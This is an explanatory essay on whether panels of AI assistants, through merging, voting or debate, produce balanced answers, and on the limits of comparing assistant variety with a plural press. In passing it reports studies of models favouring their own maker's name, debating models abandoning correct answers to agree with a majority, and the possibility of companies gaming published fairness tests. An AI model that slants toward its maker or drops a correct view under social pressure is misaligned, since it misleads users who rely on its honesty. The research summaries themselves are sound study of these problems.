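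According to Żatuchin, the two results differ because a model's own passage in Tan's study repeated what the model already believed, whereas the product descriptions all rested on the same facts. Contested questions are more like Tan's case. A synthesizer that would have argued for nuclear power may find answers that do so more convincing, whichever model wrote them. Wu and colleagues chose a synthesizer from outside the panel, so it had no answer of its own to favour, but it could still favour answers it agreed with.

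Company names can also affect a model's judgment. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a social media post and estimated how likely it was that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models tended to give a higher probability when the post carried their own maker's name than when it carried another company's. Google's Gemini did the opposite. This is a good reason to hide the assistants' names from the synthesizer, though an answer's style may still reveal which assistant wrote it.

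### What the quality tests measure

Researchers have mostly studied whether merging produces better answers, not whether it produces more balanced ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) popularized the approach in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. Six open-weight models each answered a request, then read all six answers and wrote an improved one. A single model read the six improved answers and wrote the final text. The researchers told it that some answers might be biased or wrong, and asked for one refined, accurate and comprehensive reply. They didn't ask it to report disagreements.

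On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 typical requests, the system scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then the best single model. The score estimates how often GPT-4, acting as judge, would prefer the tested answer to a reference answer. A one-sided essay on nuclear power could therefore score very well if GPT-4 preferred it.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, questioned whether the gain came from using different models. They had the same synthesizer merge six answers from WizardLM-2, the strongest of the six models. This scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for a mixture of all six models with the same number of rounds. Wang and colleagues had found the reverse, with six models scoring 61.3% and six answers from a single model scoring 56.7%. Li and colleagues suspect that Wang's team drew its repeated answers from a weaker model.

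In more than 200 further experiments, Li and colleagues found that merged answers improved with both the quality and the variety of the original answers, but depended more on quality. WizardLM-2 scored 53.1% alone and the weakest model in the mixture scored 25.4%, so including every model meant giving the synthesizer some weak answers. The leading assistants of 2026 are closer in strength, which weakens this argument against mixing them.

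*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared merging answers with choosing one on 42 tasks, including six on ethics and policy, such as how to allocate organs for transplant. It compared each method's result with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.50 means the method did no better or worse than Opus alone.

| Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
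|---|---|---|
| Judges pick the best answer from Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| The same three models vote for the best answer | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Judges pick the best of three answers from Claude Opus | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet merges the three models' answers | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The first figure was inflated because the original judges had also picked the winning answers, so the independent judges' results are more reliable. The independent judges still rated merging well below a single answer. Maryanskyy and colleagues argue that merging turns an excellent answer and two ordinary ones into a compromise. Repeated answers from Opus did not help either, perhaps because a strong recent model varies too little between attempts.

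Merging may have done poorly partly because the synthesizer, Claude Sonnet, is a smaller model than Claude Opus and merged the answers only once. When Wang and colleagues kept the same six answering models and changed only the synthesizer, the score ranged from 41.5% to 61.3%. With Grok 4.6 as synthesizer, Wu and colleagues' merged texts scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and 8 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash's on a 100-point scale, but were level with Claude Opus 5's. A good synthesizer can therefore protect a user who doesn't know which assistant is best, much as a vote can.

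On questions with a right answer, a synthesizer can do better than a vote because it can examine the reasoning. *PoTRE* (2026) tested cases where wrong answers outnumbered the right one, so a majority vote would always fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as synthesizer, recovered the right answer in 58 of 140 such cases (41%). The lowest rate among the other models was 22%. Developers can also train models to combine answers. In *The Majority is not always right* (2025), a small Qwen model working alone solved 35% of the problems in a mathematics contest. The score rose to 50% when a version trained to combine solutions reviewed several of the model's attempts.

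This ability helps with the factual part of a contested question, such as the cost of a nuclear power station. On the moral part, a synthesizer that overrules the majority has no proof to check and can only apply its own judgment. Picking the best answer doesn't solve this problem, because the reader gets one assistant's slant without the others' objections.

### What happens when assistants debate

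Yilun Du and colleagues proposed an influential form of debate in 2023. Each model first answers alone, then answers again after seeing the other models' answers. After two or more rounds, the tool usually takes a vote.

The models might correct one another's mistakes by debating, but most of the improvement could also come from the final vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects in *Debate or Vote*. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven datasets, then compared a vote on the first answers with the result after a debate.

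| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best result after a debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |

Debate usually beat a single model, but a simple vote did better than debate. The difference was largest in arithmetic, where a vote among the Qwen models was right 99% of the time and the debates were right between 43% and 84% of the time. The gaps were much smaller on other datasets, and debate sometimes beat the vote. In the dataset closest to a question of value, the models had to predict which of two replies a person had preferred, and every method was right only about half the time.

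Choi and colleagues explain the result by treating a model's belief as an urn of balls, each standing for an answer. If the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, the model answers correctly 60% of the time. After each round, the model adds one ball for every answer it has seen. Five identical models give three right answers and two wrong ones on average, which makes nine balls for the right answer and six for the wrong one, or 60% again. A single debate can shift the belief either way. Five wrong answers, for example, would reduce the share to 6 out of 15, or 40%. But averaged over many debates, the belief in the right answer doesn't change.

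This assumes that models count answers and don't weigh the reasons for them. The individual models' measured accuracy did indeed barely change from round to round. The researchers also used the answer key to stop any model from abandoning a right answer once it had given one. The Qwen models' average accuracy then rose to between 82% and 84% in most versions of the debate, which suggests that models often give up right answers because of what other models say.

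Nobody has an answer key in real use, so Choi and colleagues also tried a rule under which a model keeps its answer if the majority shares it. This raised accuracy from 73% to 76% in a two-round debate. On whether to build nuclear power stations, the rule would keep the answers of A, B and C fixed and allow only D's to change.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) provides direct evidence that groups of models suppress correct minority views. In 728 of 15,601 audits of discussions about medical questions (4.7%), a wrong consensus had overridden a correct minority view. The rate ranged from 2.6% to 6.4% across datasets. It would be higher if only discussions with a correct minority were counted. Choi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which debating models often converged on the majority's opinion even when it was a common misconception.

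### Debates about culture and politics

The strongest evidence for debate comes from Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*. Their models judged whether characters in 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries followed local etiquette, broke it or did neither. The researchers tested all 21 possible pairs of seven small models. The two models in each pair answered, commented on each other's answer and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, decided.

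Single models averaged about 67% accuracy, and the debates reached 76.3%. The models improved individually too, to averages of 69.1% and 74.2%, so the larger model wasn't responsible for the whole gain. Debate also reduced the gap between cultures. With single models, accuracy for the average cultural group was 96.0% of the accuracy for English-speaking countries, and after debate it was 97.2%.

These pairs could gain more from debate than Choi and colleagues' identical copies could, because some of the models came from developers in Korea, China and Singapore, and the best model differed from one country to another. But Gemma 2 27B was right 79.2% of the time without debate, so a user with access to it would have done better to ask it directly. The stories also have an answer key, and the researchers gave the models the relevant rule of etiquette. The experiment therefore shows that debate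 can help models apply a known custom, not that it helps them represent a dispute about whether the custom is right.

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) assigned small models the roles of a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated politics, and had them debate abortion, climate change, gun violence and illegal immigration for ten rounds. Another small model, Mistral 7B, scored every statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a position on the issue.

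The Republicans generally drifted towards the neutral participant, while the Democrats and the neutral participant stayed near their starting positions. In one debate about a factory that would create thousands of jobs but increase emissions, the Republican came to oppose the factory more and more firmly. The neutral participant's views were closer to the Democrats', so the Republicans were moving towards the model's default position rather than the political centre. Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues had found a similar drift to the left in 2024, with different models.

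The pattern had exceptions. On gun control, the Republican first softened and then returned to stronger opposition. Some groups with two members from the same party and one neutral participant became more extreme. Speaking order also mattered in the early rounds, when all participants leaned towards whichever partisan had spoken first, but this effect had mostly disappeared by the closing statements.

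The drift may only show that small models are bad at keeping up the role of a Republican for ten rounds. An assistant trained to take a position may hold it longer than one playing a role. DeepSeek, for example, kept most of its positions on China when Alali and colleagues presented opposing arguments. In a debate among assistants, the views most likely to survive may be the ones that companies and governments have deliberately trained in, so an assistant's persistence doesn't show that its argument is good.

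### Letting people object to the draft

The assistants in these debates would not be affected by the policies they discuss, and they cannot complain later that the final text misrepresented them. In the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, the participants are people. Group members write down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept. The system selects a draft by predicting how each member would rank the options. The members then criticise the draft, and the model revises it using their criticisms.

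The machine grew out of work by Michiel Bakker and colleagues, who in 2022 trained a model to predict how much each person would approve of a statement and used the predictions to steer drafts towards wide agreement. A draft succeeds only if the people whose opinions went into it endorse it, a test that panels of assistants lack.

A statement that everyone can accept may help a group that has to live with a decision, but a balanced answer has a different goal. A reader who wants to understand the dispute over nuclear power needs to know what the two sides can't agree on, and a search for common ground tends to remove that.

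### Keeping disagreement visible

A tool can avoid some of these losses by collecting every answer before any assistant sees another's, and by keeping the originals available. Choi and colleagues' results support this, since votes on the first answers were generally more accurate than votes after a debate. With the originals, a reader can also see whether D changed its answer during the debate and judge whether it had a good reason. Microsoft's Council already keeps both of its original reports.

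Attribution helps a reader trace a claim to its source. Wu and colleagues' system saves notes that record which answer made which claim. Wu and colleagues used these notes to trace how some estimates and qualifications reached the final text, and anyone can use them to check whether a point was lost during note-taking or writing. The researchers did not test whether the labels help keep points in the final text. Given the results in *Value Leakage*, it is probably safest to call the answers A, B and C while the synthesizer works and restore the companies' names for the reader.

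The synthesizer could also list separately the points that only one assistant made, with the conclusion and the reason for each. On nuclear power, one line would be enough: "D opposes new stations because future generations cannot consent to the waste." Perplexity's and Microsoft's tools already report where the models differ. Wu and colleagues' comparison comes closest to testing such a list. The version with notes kept more of these points (51.1% against 43.7%), but the two versions differed in other ways, and on the 68 questions where the records showed matching model versions, merging without notes scored 1.7 points higher overall, so the value of the notes remains uncertain. A list of minority points would also need to separate factual claims from moral ones, or an invented statistic could appear beside D's objection as if both were neglected views.

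*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) proposes a more thorough change, in which a formal rule first combines the opinions on each aspect of the subject and a language model then only puts the result into words. Models that summarize conflicting reviews usually select what to keep while writing, which can suggest a consensus that does not exist. A reader could inspect the rule, unlike the selections a model makes as it writes. The rule would still have to report moral disagreements rather than resolve them as contradictions.

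Rotating the synthesizer would prevent one company's assistant from always writing the final text. Wang and colleagues showed that changing the synthesizer changes the quality of the result, but neither they nor the later studies of merging tested whether rotation makes answers more balanced. Rotation would vary the slant from question to question without removing it from any particular answer. Having two synthesizers from different companies merge the same answers would be more useful to the individual reader, who could compare the two texts to find points that one synthesizer left out.

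An easier check, also untested, would borrow from the Habermas Machine by sending the draft back to each assistant and asking it to name anything important that is missing. D could then point out that the draft calls its objection a "concern". But an assistant that gives way to the majority in a debate might also approve a draft that drops its argument, so the tool should compare the draft with D's first answer rather than rely on D's approval.

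## How far the comparison with a plural press holds

Some advocates of open AI argue that a wide choice of assistants will protect people from slant, as a wide choice of newspapers does. This is a larger claim than any made for voting or merging. In a country with a healthy press, even someone who reads only one newspaper benefits from the others, because they can expose its mistakes and publish what it leaves out. If assistants worked like that, people could benefit from their variety without consulting a panel.

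### Who makes the argument

The comparison's best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. In a speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said that people need a wide choice of assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of the press". He argued that people already ask assistants questions they once took to a library or a primary source, and that assistants will increasingly control what information reaches them. A handful of companies in the United States and China make the leading assistants, and LeCun said that "there is no such thing as an unbiased AI system". He concluded that relying on so few systems would endanger cultures, languages, political variety and democracy.

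At the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026, LeCun said that "the plurality of the press contributes to a balanced depiction of reality", according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he also compared the implicit bias of every model to that of every newspaper.

LeCun's earlier argument for variety had a different aim. He told the UN Security Council that assistants must be "numerous and diverse to represent all cultures and value systems" (*9821st meeting*, 2024). But representation doesn't guarantee balance. If every community has a newspaper that defends the community's views, the press represents everyone, yet someone who reads only one of these newspapers still gets a one-sided account.

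LeCun's remedy is Project Tapestry, a plan by the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of companies and research institutions. Partners around the world would train one open model together, then each adapt it to their own language, laws and values.

### Many outlets or one impartial outlet

Democracies can give people a range of views through many separate outlets, each free to have its own slant (external pluralism), or through one outlet that has to present all sides (internal pluralism). Britain uses both. Its newspapers may campaign for a party, but its broadcasters must treat politics with "due impartiality", which the regulator Ofcom enforces. "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so the rule doesn't require false balance.

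A panel of assistants is an attempt at external pluralism, but most of the companies that make the assistants promise internal pluralism by presenting their products as neutral. This makes an assistant's slant harder to allow for than a newspaper's. British readers generally know that the *Guardian* leans left and the *Daily Telegraph* leans right, whereas Grok's reputation has been a poor guide to its answers.

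Economists have studied how and when a plural press can keep people well informed. Three of their models can help test LeCun's comparison.

### Opposite slants

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers enjoy news that confirms their beliefs, and that newspapers give it to them by choosing which facts to print. In their example, unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and gives the new rate but not the old one. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight" and reports a rise of just 0.2 points without giving the rate. Neither prints anything false, and a reader of both can work out that the old rate was 6.1%.

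The model puts the news, the facts and readers' beliefs on one scale. If the facts point to d and a newspaper slants towards a belief B, it reports:

n = (φB + χd) / (φ + χ)

Suppose readers like confirmation (φ) as much as they dislike slant (χ), the facts are neutral (d = 0), and every reader is optimistic about the economy, with a belief of +1. A newspaper with no competitors slants towards +1 and reports 0.5. If a second newspaper enters the market, it also reports 0.5, so readers pay less but get no better information.

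Now suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to +1. A single newspaper serves them best by slanting towards the middle, so it reports 0. Two rival newspapers slant towards −1.5 and +1.5, beyond their most extreme readers, because they can charge more when they aren't competing for the same readers. They report −0.75 and +0.75. Competition has made the news worse for anyone who reads one newspaper, but someone who reads both can recover all the facts.

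The direction of the slants matters. Suppose, as a second example, that a city caps rents, and newspapers A and C support the cap while B opposes it.

| Fact | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants' rents fell | Prints | Omits | Prints |
| Evictions fell | Prints | Omits | Prints |
| Builders started fewer homes | Omits | Prints | Prints |
| Landlords made fewer repairs | Omits | Prints | Omits |

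Someone who reads A and B learns all four facts. Someone who reads A and C learns only the three that C reports. If rents also rose in neighbouring towns and none of the three newspapers printed that, reading all of them wouldn't reveal it. Mullainathan and Shleifer allow for such gaps in a footnote. If a newspaper prints only some of the facts its opponent omits, comparing the two still helps, but less.

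Real newspapers behave somewhat like those in the model. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) found that right-wing American newspapers sold relatively more copies in areas with more Republicans, even within one local market, and that left-wing newspapers sold relatively fewer. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson studied early twentieth-century newspapers and found that they catered to their readers' politics and also tried to differ from their competitors, according to the abstract Sokol posted.

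Whether assistants have opposite slants depends on the subject. DeepSeek and most American models disagree about Xinjiang, so a user who asks both can read the Chinese government's case and its critics' case. On taxes or immigration, most assistants lean the same way, and comparing them is more like reading newspapers A and C. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect newspapers to lean the same way too on subjects where a country's readers agree, such as a rival country.

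A few companies build assistants with an opposite slant. When Brookings tested Gab's conservative chatbot, Arya, it rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot rated both at 50 or didn't answer. But Arya is an unreliable counterweight, because its answers varied on 42.5% of the 80 questions Brookings asked it three times each.

Assistants can also adapt to each user. A newspaper has to choose one slant for all its readers, which is why two competing newspapers end up on opposite sides. An assistant that knows a user's opinion can slant its answers towards that one person. In the model, every company then faces an audience with a single belief. If the user's belief is +1, two competing assistants both report 0.5, and the user learns nothing by comparing them. Current assistants probably adapt much less than this, but memory of past conversations gives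 them more to adapt to.

Another assumption of the model is that newspapers leave facts out but never invent them. Assistants do both. Someone who collects every claim from four assistants can fill in facts that one of them left out, but will also collect their inventions and have to check the claims to remove them.

### Competition to be first and to be right

Newspapers also compete to break stories and to catch one another's mistakes. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) argues that having more independently owned outlets can limit bias, partly because competitors push each other to invest in prompt and accurate reporting.

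In another paper, on media bias and reputation, Gentzkow and Shapiro explain why this pressure sometimes fails. Readers can't check most stories, so they judge a newspaper partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a minister took a bribe, and thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or poor (right half the time). The reader then expects an excellent newspaper to report a bribe with 80% probability and a poor one with 50% probability. If the newspaper reports a bribe, the reader's confidence that it is excellent rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. If it reports that the minister is innocent, that confidence falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%, even if the report is true.

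The newspaper therefore has a reason to tell readers what they expect. The incentive changes if a trial later establishes the facts. Readers then have a confidence of 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%, in a newspaper that turns out to be right, whichever verdict it reported, and no confidence in one that turns out to be wrong. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less bias when readers get independent evidence about what happened. Competitors can supply some of that evidence, which is one reason independent ownership can help.

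Competitors can do much less to expose an AI assistant's errors than a newspaper's. Rival newspapers can read every page a newspaper prints, but Google can't see what ChatGPT told a particular user. If the answer was wrong, no competitor can publish a correction. OpenAI doesn't normally tell the user about the error later, whereas a newspaper can print a correction where the same readers may see it.

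Outside audits partly fill this gap. Full Fact, the *Washington Post* and others ask chatbots the same questions and publish the results, which gives companies a reason to fix the failures that auditors find. But auditors see a tiny sample of answers, and companies may have changed the models by the time anyone reads the results. A panel also lets its users check an answer against others immediately, but it doesn't give everyone else the protection that a competitive press can.

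Assistants mostly repeat what other people have published, so they don't compete to break news the way newspapers do. Their growth could even reduce the original reporting they depend on. Brookings cites research showing that people are less likely to click on links when a search produces an AI summary, and newspapers earn money from visits to their sites.

Competition isn't a complete remedy for newspapers either. Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media* reports objections that market pressure can lead to cuts in reporting and that falsehoods can survive intense competition. It also reports that critics of the competitive model cite the BBC as a high-quality news service with some protection from the market.

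### The price of silence

A government that wants to hide a scandal has to silence every newspaper that knows about it. Besley and Prat (2006) show in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* why this becomes expensive. Suppose five newspapers have evidence against a minister, and the story is worth £10 million in sales and advertising. If all five publish, each earns £2 million. But if four stay silent, the fifth can earn the full £10 million by publishing alone, so the government has to pay each paper £10 million, or £50 million in total.

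That offer would fail. If four newspapers stay silent, the fifth can publish alone and earn the whole £10 million. The government therefore has to pay each of them as if it were the only one to speak, which costs £50 million. In general, the government can afford to silence the press only if:

n × τ × a ≤ r

Here n is the number of newspapers, a is what the story would earn for a newspaper that published it alone, r is what staying in office is worth to the government, and τ is what it costs the government to give a newspaper £1 of benefit. If a is £10 million, r is £60 million and τ is 1, the government can silence five newspapers but not seven. If laws against corruption raise τ to 2, it can't silence even five, because that would cost £100 million.

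Besides money, a government can offer favourable regulation for the owner's other businesses or an exclusive interview with the prime minister. Besley and Prat show that having many newspapers protects the press against offers of interviews too, because an exclusive is worth little if every newspaper gets one.

Some evidence fits the model. In data from 88 countries, national leaders had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where the top five newspapers had more than 75% of the market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also higher in the concentrated markets. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and don't claim that concentration caused the difference. They also warn that more outlets can increase bias when the bias comes from readers' or reporters' beliefs rather than from governments. Stronger competition might also reduce what each newspaper can earn from a story. If that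 amount fell from £10 million to £6 million, seven newspapers would cost £42 million, and the government in the example could afford them.

The protection depends on two features of the press that assistants mostly lack. First, a newspaper that refuses the government's offer gains readers because everyone can see its scoop. An assistant gains less by refusing, because only people who ask about the scandal see its honest answer, and users of the silent assistants may never notice what they are missing. Second, newspapers can uncover evidence themselves, while assistants usually depend on newspapers, courts or leaked documents for it. If a government keeps a story out of the press, few assistants will be able to report it, so the government doesn't have to approach their makers.

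Besley and Prat's model also concerns governments that must persuade outlets one at a time. A government with legal power over every AI company in its territory can issue one rule for all of them, which takes about the same effort for three companies as for thirty. China's rules on political content work like this. Adding a fourth Chinese assistant to a panel therefore gives little protection against censorship by Beijing, while adding a first French or American one may give a lot. For questions that a government considers sensitive, the number of independent jurisdictions is a better guide to a panel's protection against censorship than the number of companies.

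A panel of American assistants has a similar weakness. Maddyness reports that a US decision in June 2026 suspended foreign users' access to some of Anthropic's tools. The decision concerned access rather than political content, but it showed that one government can remove an assistant from panels around the world. This supports LeCun's case for open models, since a government can't easily recall copies that people already have on their own computers.

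### Ownership rules and shared text

Many countries don't rely on the market alone to keep the press plural. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* lists laws that protect a free press among several safeguards against media capture, the control of news by political or economic interests. Besley and Prat suggest that anyone assessing a media merger or reform ask whether it changes the number of independent news producers and whether it makes them easier for the government to reward.

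The European Media Freedom Act addresses both. Most of its rules have applied since August 2025. News providers must disclose who owns them, and public authorities must publish how much they spend on advertising and which outlets receive the money. EU countries must assess whether large media mergers would harm pluralism or editorial independence. The act also contains safeguards for the independence of public broadcasters.

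These rules apply to services that take editorial responsibility for what they publish. A newspaper's editor decides what goes in and is responsible for it. Nobody at OpenAI or DeepSeek approves an answer before the user reads it, so an ordinary assistant probably falls outside the act's definition of a media service. The act does cover publishers' use of AI. To receive certain protections on very large online platforms, a publisher must declare that it doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

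The ownership rules would help less with assistants than they do with newspapers. Users can find out that Google makes Gemini, but not which texts Google used for training, what it told the people who rated the answers, or how much it borrowed from other models. Assistants with different owners may still give much the same information, as newspapers do when they print the same news agency report. If the agency gets a death toll wrong, the newspapers will repeat it, and a reader who checks three of them will be more confident in the wrong number. Newspapers usually name the agency, so a careful reader can tell that the three reports have one source, but assistants rarely identify the sources of what they learned in training.

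Truth Social's chatbot, Truth Search, is a clear case of a separate brand with a shared supplier. According to Brookings, it runs on Perplexity's answer engine, and Truth Social seems to have significantly changed only the choice of sources, which are conservative and often have little connection to the question. Someone who compared Truth Search with Perplexity might think they had consulted two opposing assistants.

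AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) proposes a similar structure on a larger scale, which it describes as "one base model, many owners". Each partner would train the model on its own data and send back only the updated weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The project would merge these updates into the shared base. A mistake in the base could then appear in every member of a panel of ten national assistants built this way, even though the panel would look very plural if judged by its number of owners.

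Early results suggest that making such models culturally different is hard. The AI Alliance reported in September 2026 that further training on culturally grounded text changed a model's answers to surveys about values but didn't significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. An audit based on questionnaires could therefore find cultural differences between models that users wouldn't notice. The project also found that merging the partners' updates half as often made the result about a third worse. A good base model may therefore require frequent merging, even if that makes the partners' models more alike.

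This was a first experiment, and one of the project's next goals is to close the gap between survey answers and behaviour. Political differences between assistants also seem to come largely from later training, which each partner would control, so two Tapestry assistants might give the same wrong date but disagree about a border. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) argues that people won't use national models that are much weaker than the leading ones, and few countries can afford to build a leading one alone. A newspaper is much cheaper to start. If the alternative to ten assistants with a shared base is two or three American and Chinese ones, rather than ten independent ones, the shared base could still increase variety.

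### Even-handedness within one assistant

Brookings argues against relying on competing slants at all, because it thinks training conservative assistants to offset liberal ones would only deepen divisions among people who already get their information from separate sources. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, too, someone who reads only one newspaper is worse off after competition pushes the newspapers' slants further apart. A user who asks only one assistant benefits if that assistant becomes fairer, but not from an opposing assistant they never open.

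Perfect neutrality isn't possible. Brookings cites Stanford researchers who point out that training text contains biases, that users bring their own political signals, and that a moderate position is still a political position. They recommend approximating neutrality by presenting all reasonable viewpoints, declining some political questions or labelling answers that aren't neutral. Brookings adds that the people companies recruit to rate answers should come from a wider range of political backgrounds.

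OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their own in late 2025. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on political and cultural subjects, with wordings that range from neutral to strongly partisan. Another model then checks the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the assistant's own
- covering only one side when several are legitimate
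- refusing political questions without good reason

Anthropic's test uses pairs of opposite requests. In one pair, a model has to explain why the Democrats' approach to health care is better, then why the Republicans' is. A grading model compares the two answers for depth, quality of argument and willingness to help. It also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the tested model refused. This can reveal a slant that no single answer would show, such as three detailed paragraphs for one party and a short, heavily qualified one for the other.

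Both tests resemble ordinary requests more closely than a political quiz does, but each can miss some faults. OpenAI's test depends on a judgment of what a neutral answer looks like, so if the grading model leans left, a left-leaning answer may pass as neutral. Anthropic's test avoids some of this problem by comparing a model with itself. But two equally thin essays could score as even-handed, and a test built around two parties can't show whether an answer covers the six views that Americans held on gun control. Where the evidence favours one side, a model could also score well by giving false balance.

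The larger problem is that each AI company writes its own definition of fairness, tests its own product and decides what to publish. A British broadcaster, by contrast, doesn't have the final say on whether it was impartial, because viewers can complain and Ofcom can rule against it. Brookings criticises OpenAI for giving little detail about how it developed its prompts and no way to reproduce the work. It also says that outsiders can't tell whether the two companies' tests measure the same thing, whether a company could game them or whether anyone has audited them. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions in November 2025, which answers part of this criticism but also makes it easier to train a model to pass the test.

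Brookings therefore calls for a shared standard that outsiders can use to test every assistant. An independent body could keep some questions secret and change them regularly, so that companies couldn't train for them. But if every company trained its assistant to satisfy one definition of fairness, a mistake in that definition would spread to every assistant.

It is risky for a whole country to rely on one assistant, even a very fair one, because its owner can change it overnight, as xAI did with Grok. In Besley and Prat's formula, n would be 1, so the government in the example could pay £10 million to silence it. External pluralism protects people against such changes if they have other assistants to turn to and can tell that something has changed.

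### Variety across generations of models

The press comparison concerns what people read today, but variety among assistants may also affect what later assistants learn. Continued training on machine-written text could cause knowledge collapse, a narrowing towards a small and possibly inaccurate set of ideas.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several different models resist knowledge collapse better than one. They took a fixed set of Wikipedia text and divided it among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its own share and then generated new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled the output, divided it equally among the copies and trained them again, for ten rounds in all.

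After each round, they measured the models' perplexity on human-written Wikipedia text that the models hadn't trained on. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

A single model trained on all the text did best at first but deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly, because each model had so little text, and then improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best, and the best number kept rising as the average covered more rounds. With models almost three times as large, 16 did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original Wikipedia text in every round helped the single model most but hardly changed the best number of models.

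These results give some support to LeCun's case for variety, but the models were tiny by current standards, with at most 355 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Perplexity also doesn't measure accuracy or the range of viewpoints covered. Part of the benefit may have come from giving each model less text, since training on a lot of poor text does more damage than training on a little. Hodel and West checked several such explanations and concluded that none could fully explain the differences.

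Another difference from the AI market is that the experiment's models began as identical copies and became different because each one trained on separate text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have separate owners but probably learned from much of the same web. The results therefore support having assistants with different sources more strongly than they support having more companies.

Hodel and West recommend that governments require more openness about training data, monitor how similar models are becoming and subsidise models that use uncommon data or serve minority communities. They also suggest limits on the dominance of any single model. These proposals resemble media pluralism law, except that a regulator would count how many assistants learned from different material as well as how many have different owners.

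## What readers do with several answers

Readers benefit from a variety of assistants only if they consult more than one, notice where the answers conflict, and judge which is better supported. In the economic model of news, readers do all this without effort, but real readers are short of time and have opinions of their own.

### How many people use several assistants

The average American chatbot user already uses more than one brand. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*, and about half said they use chatbots. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports from the same survey that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI. With three smaller brands, the shares add up to 116% of adults, and since only about half of adults use chatbots,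 that is roughly 2.3 brands per user.

The number of services per user is lower over a shorter period. In March, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults which services they had used in the past week. Half had used at least one, and the shares of adults who used each service add up to 85%, or about 1.7 services per user.

People can use two assistants without comparing their answers. Someone who drafts a letter with Copilot and asks ChatGPT about a tax reform has only one answer about the reform. In the Ipsos survey, 47% of Gemini users had seen an AI summary above ordinary Google results, and 61% of Copilot users had used it inside another Microsoft product, such as Word. The survey also found that 62% of users did only one or two quick tasks even on their busiest day of the week.

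People who pay for an AI assistant are more likely to use several. The data company YipitData examined the receipts of 17,130 Americans who paid for Google's AI plans in the first half of 2026 and found that 37.8% also paid for ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity. But only 3% of adults told Ipsos they pay for Gemini themselves.

Fewer people use assistants for news and politics, the subjects on which balance matters most. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents across its international survey get news from chatbots each week, and 1% call them their main source. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a poll of 1,000 American adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to learn about politics.

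### How many check the answers

According to Press Gazette, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. They most often click for more detail, but the Reuters Institute found that they are more likely than users of search engines or social media to click to verify the news or learn about its source. A third of chatbot news users also ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable, which means the chatbot is evaluating sources that could have been used to correct its own answers.

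In a six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they regularly click the links, and 28% said they rarely or never do. Regular clicking was more common among those who trusted the answers (46%) than among those who distrusted them (20%). Perhaps people mostly use the links to read more rather than to check the answers, or perhaps those who click come to trust the answers because the sources support them.

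The security company F-Secure (2026) found that almost 90% of users think checking a chatbot's answers is mostly or fully their own responsibility, but only 30% do so regularly. F-Secure sells protection against online risks, so it has an interest in such a result. The figures are also self-reported, and many people overstate their good habits.

### What one slanted assistant can do

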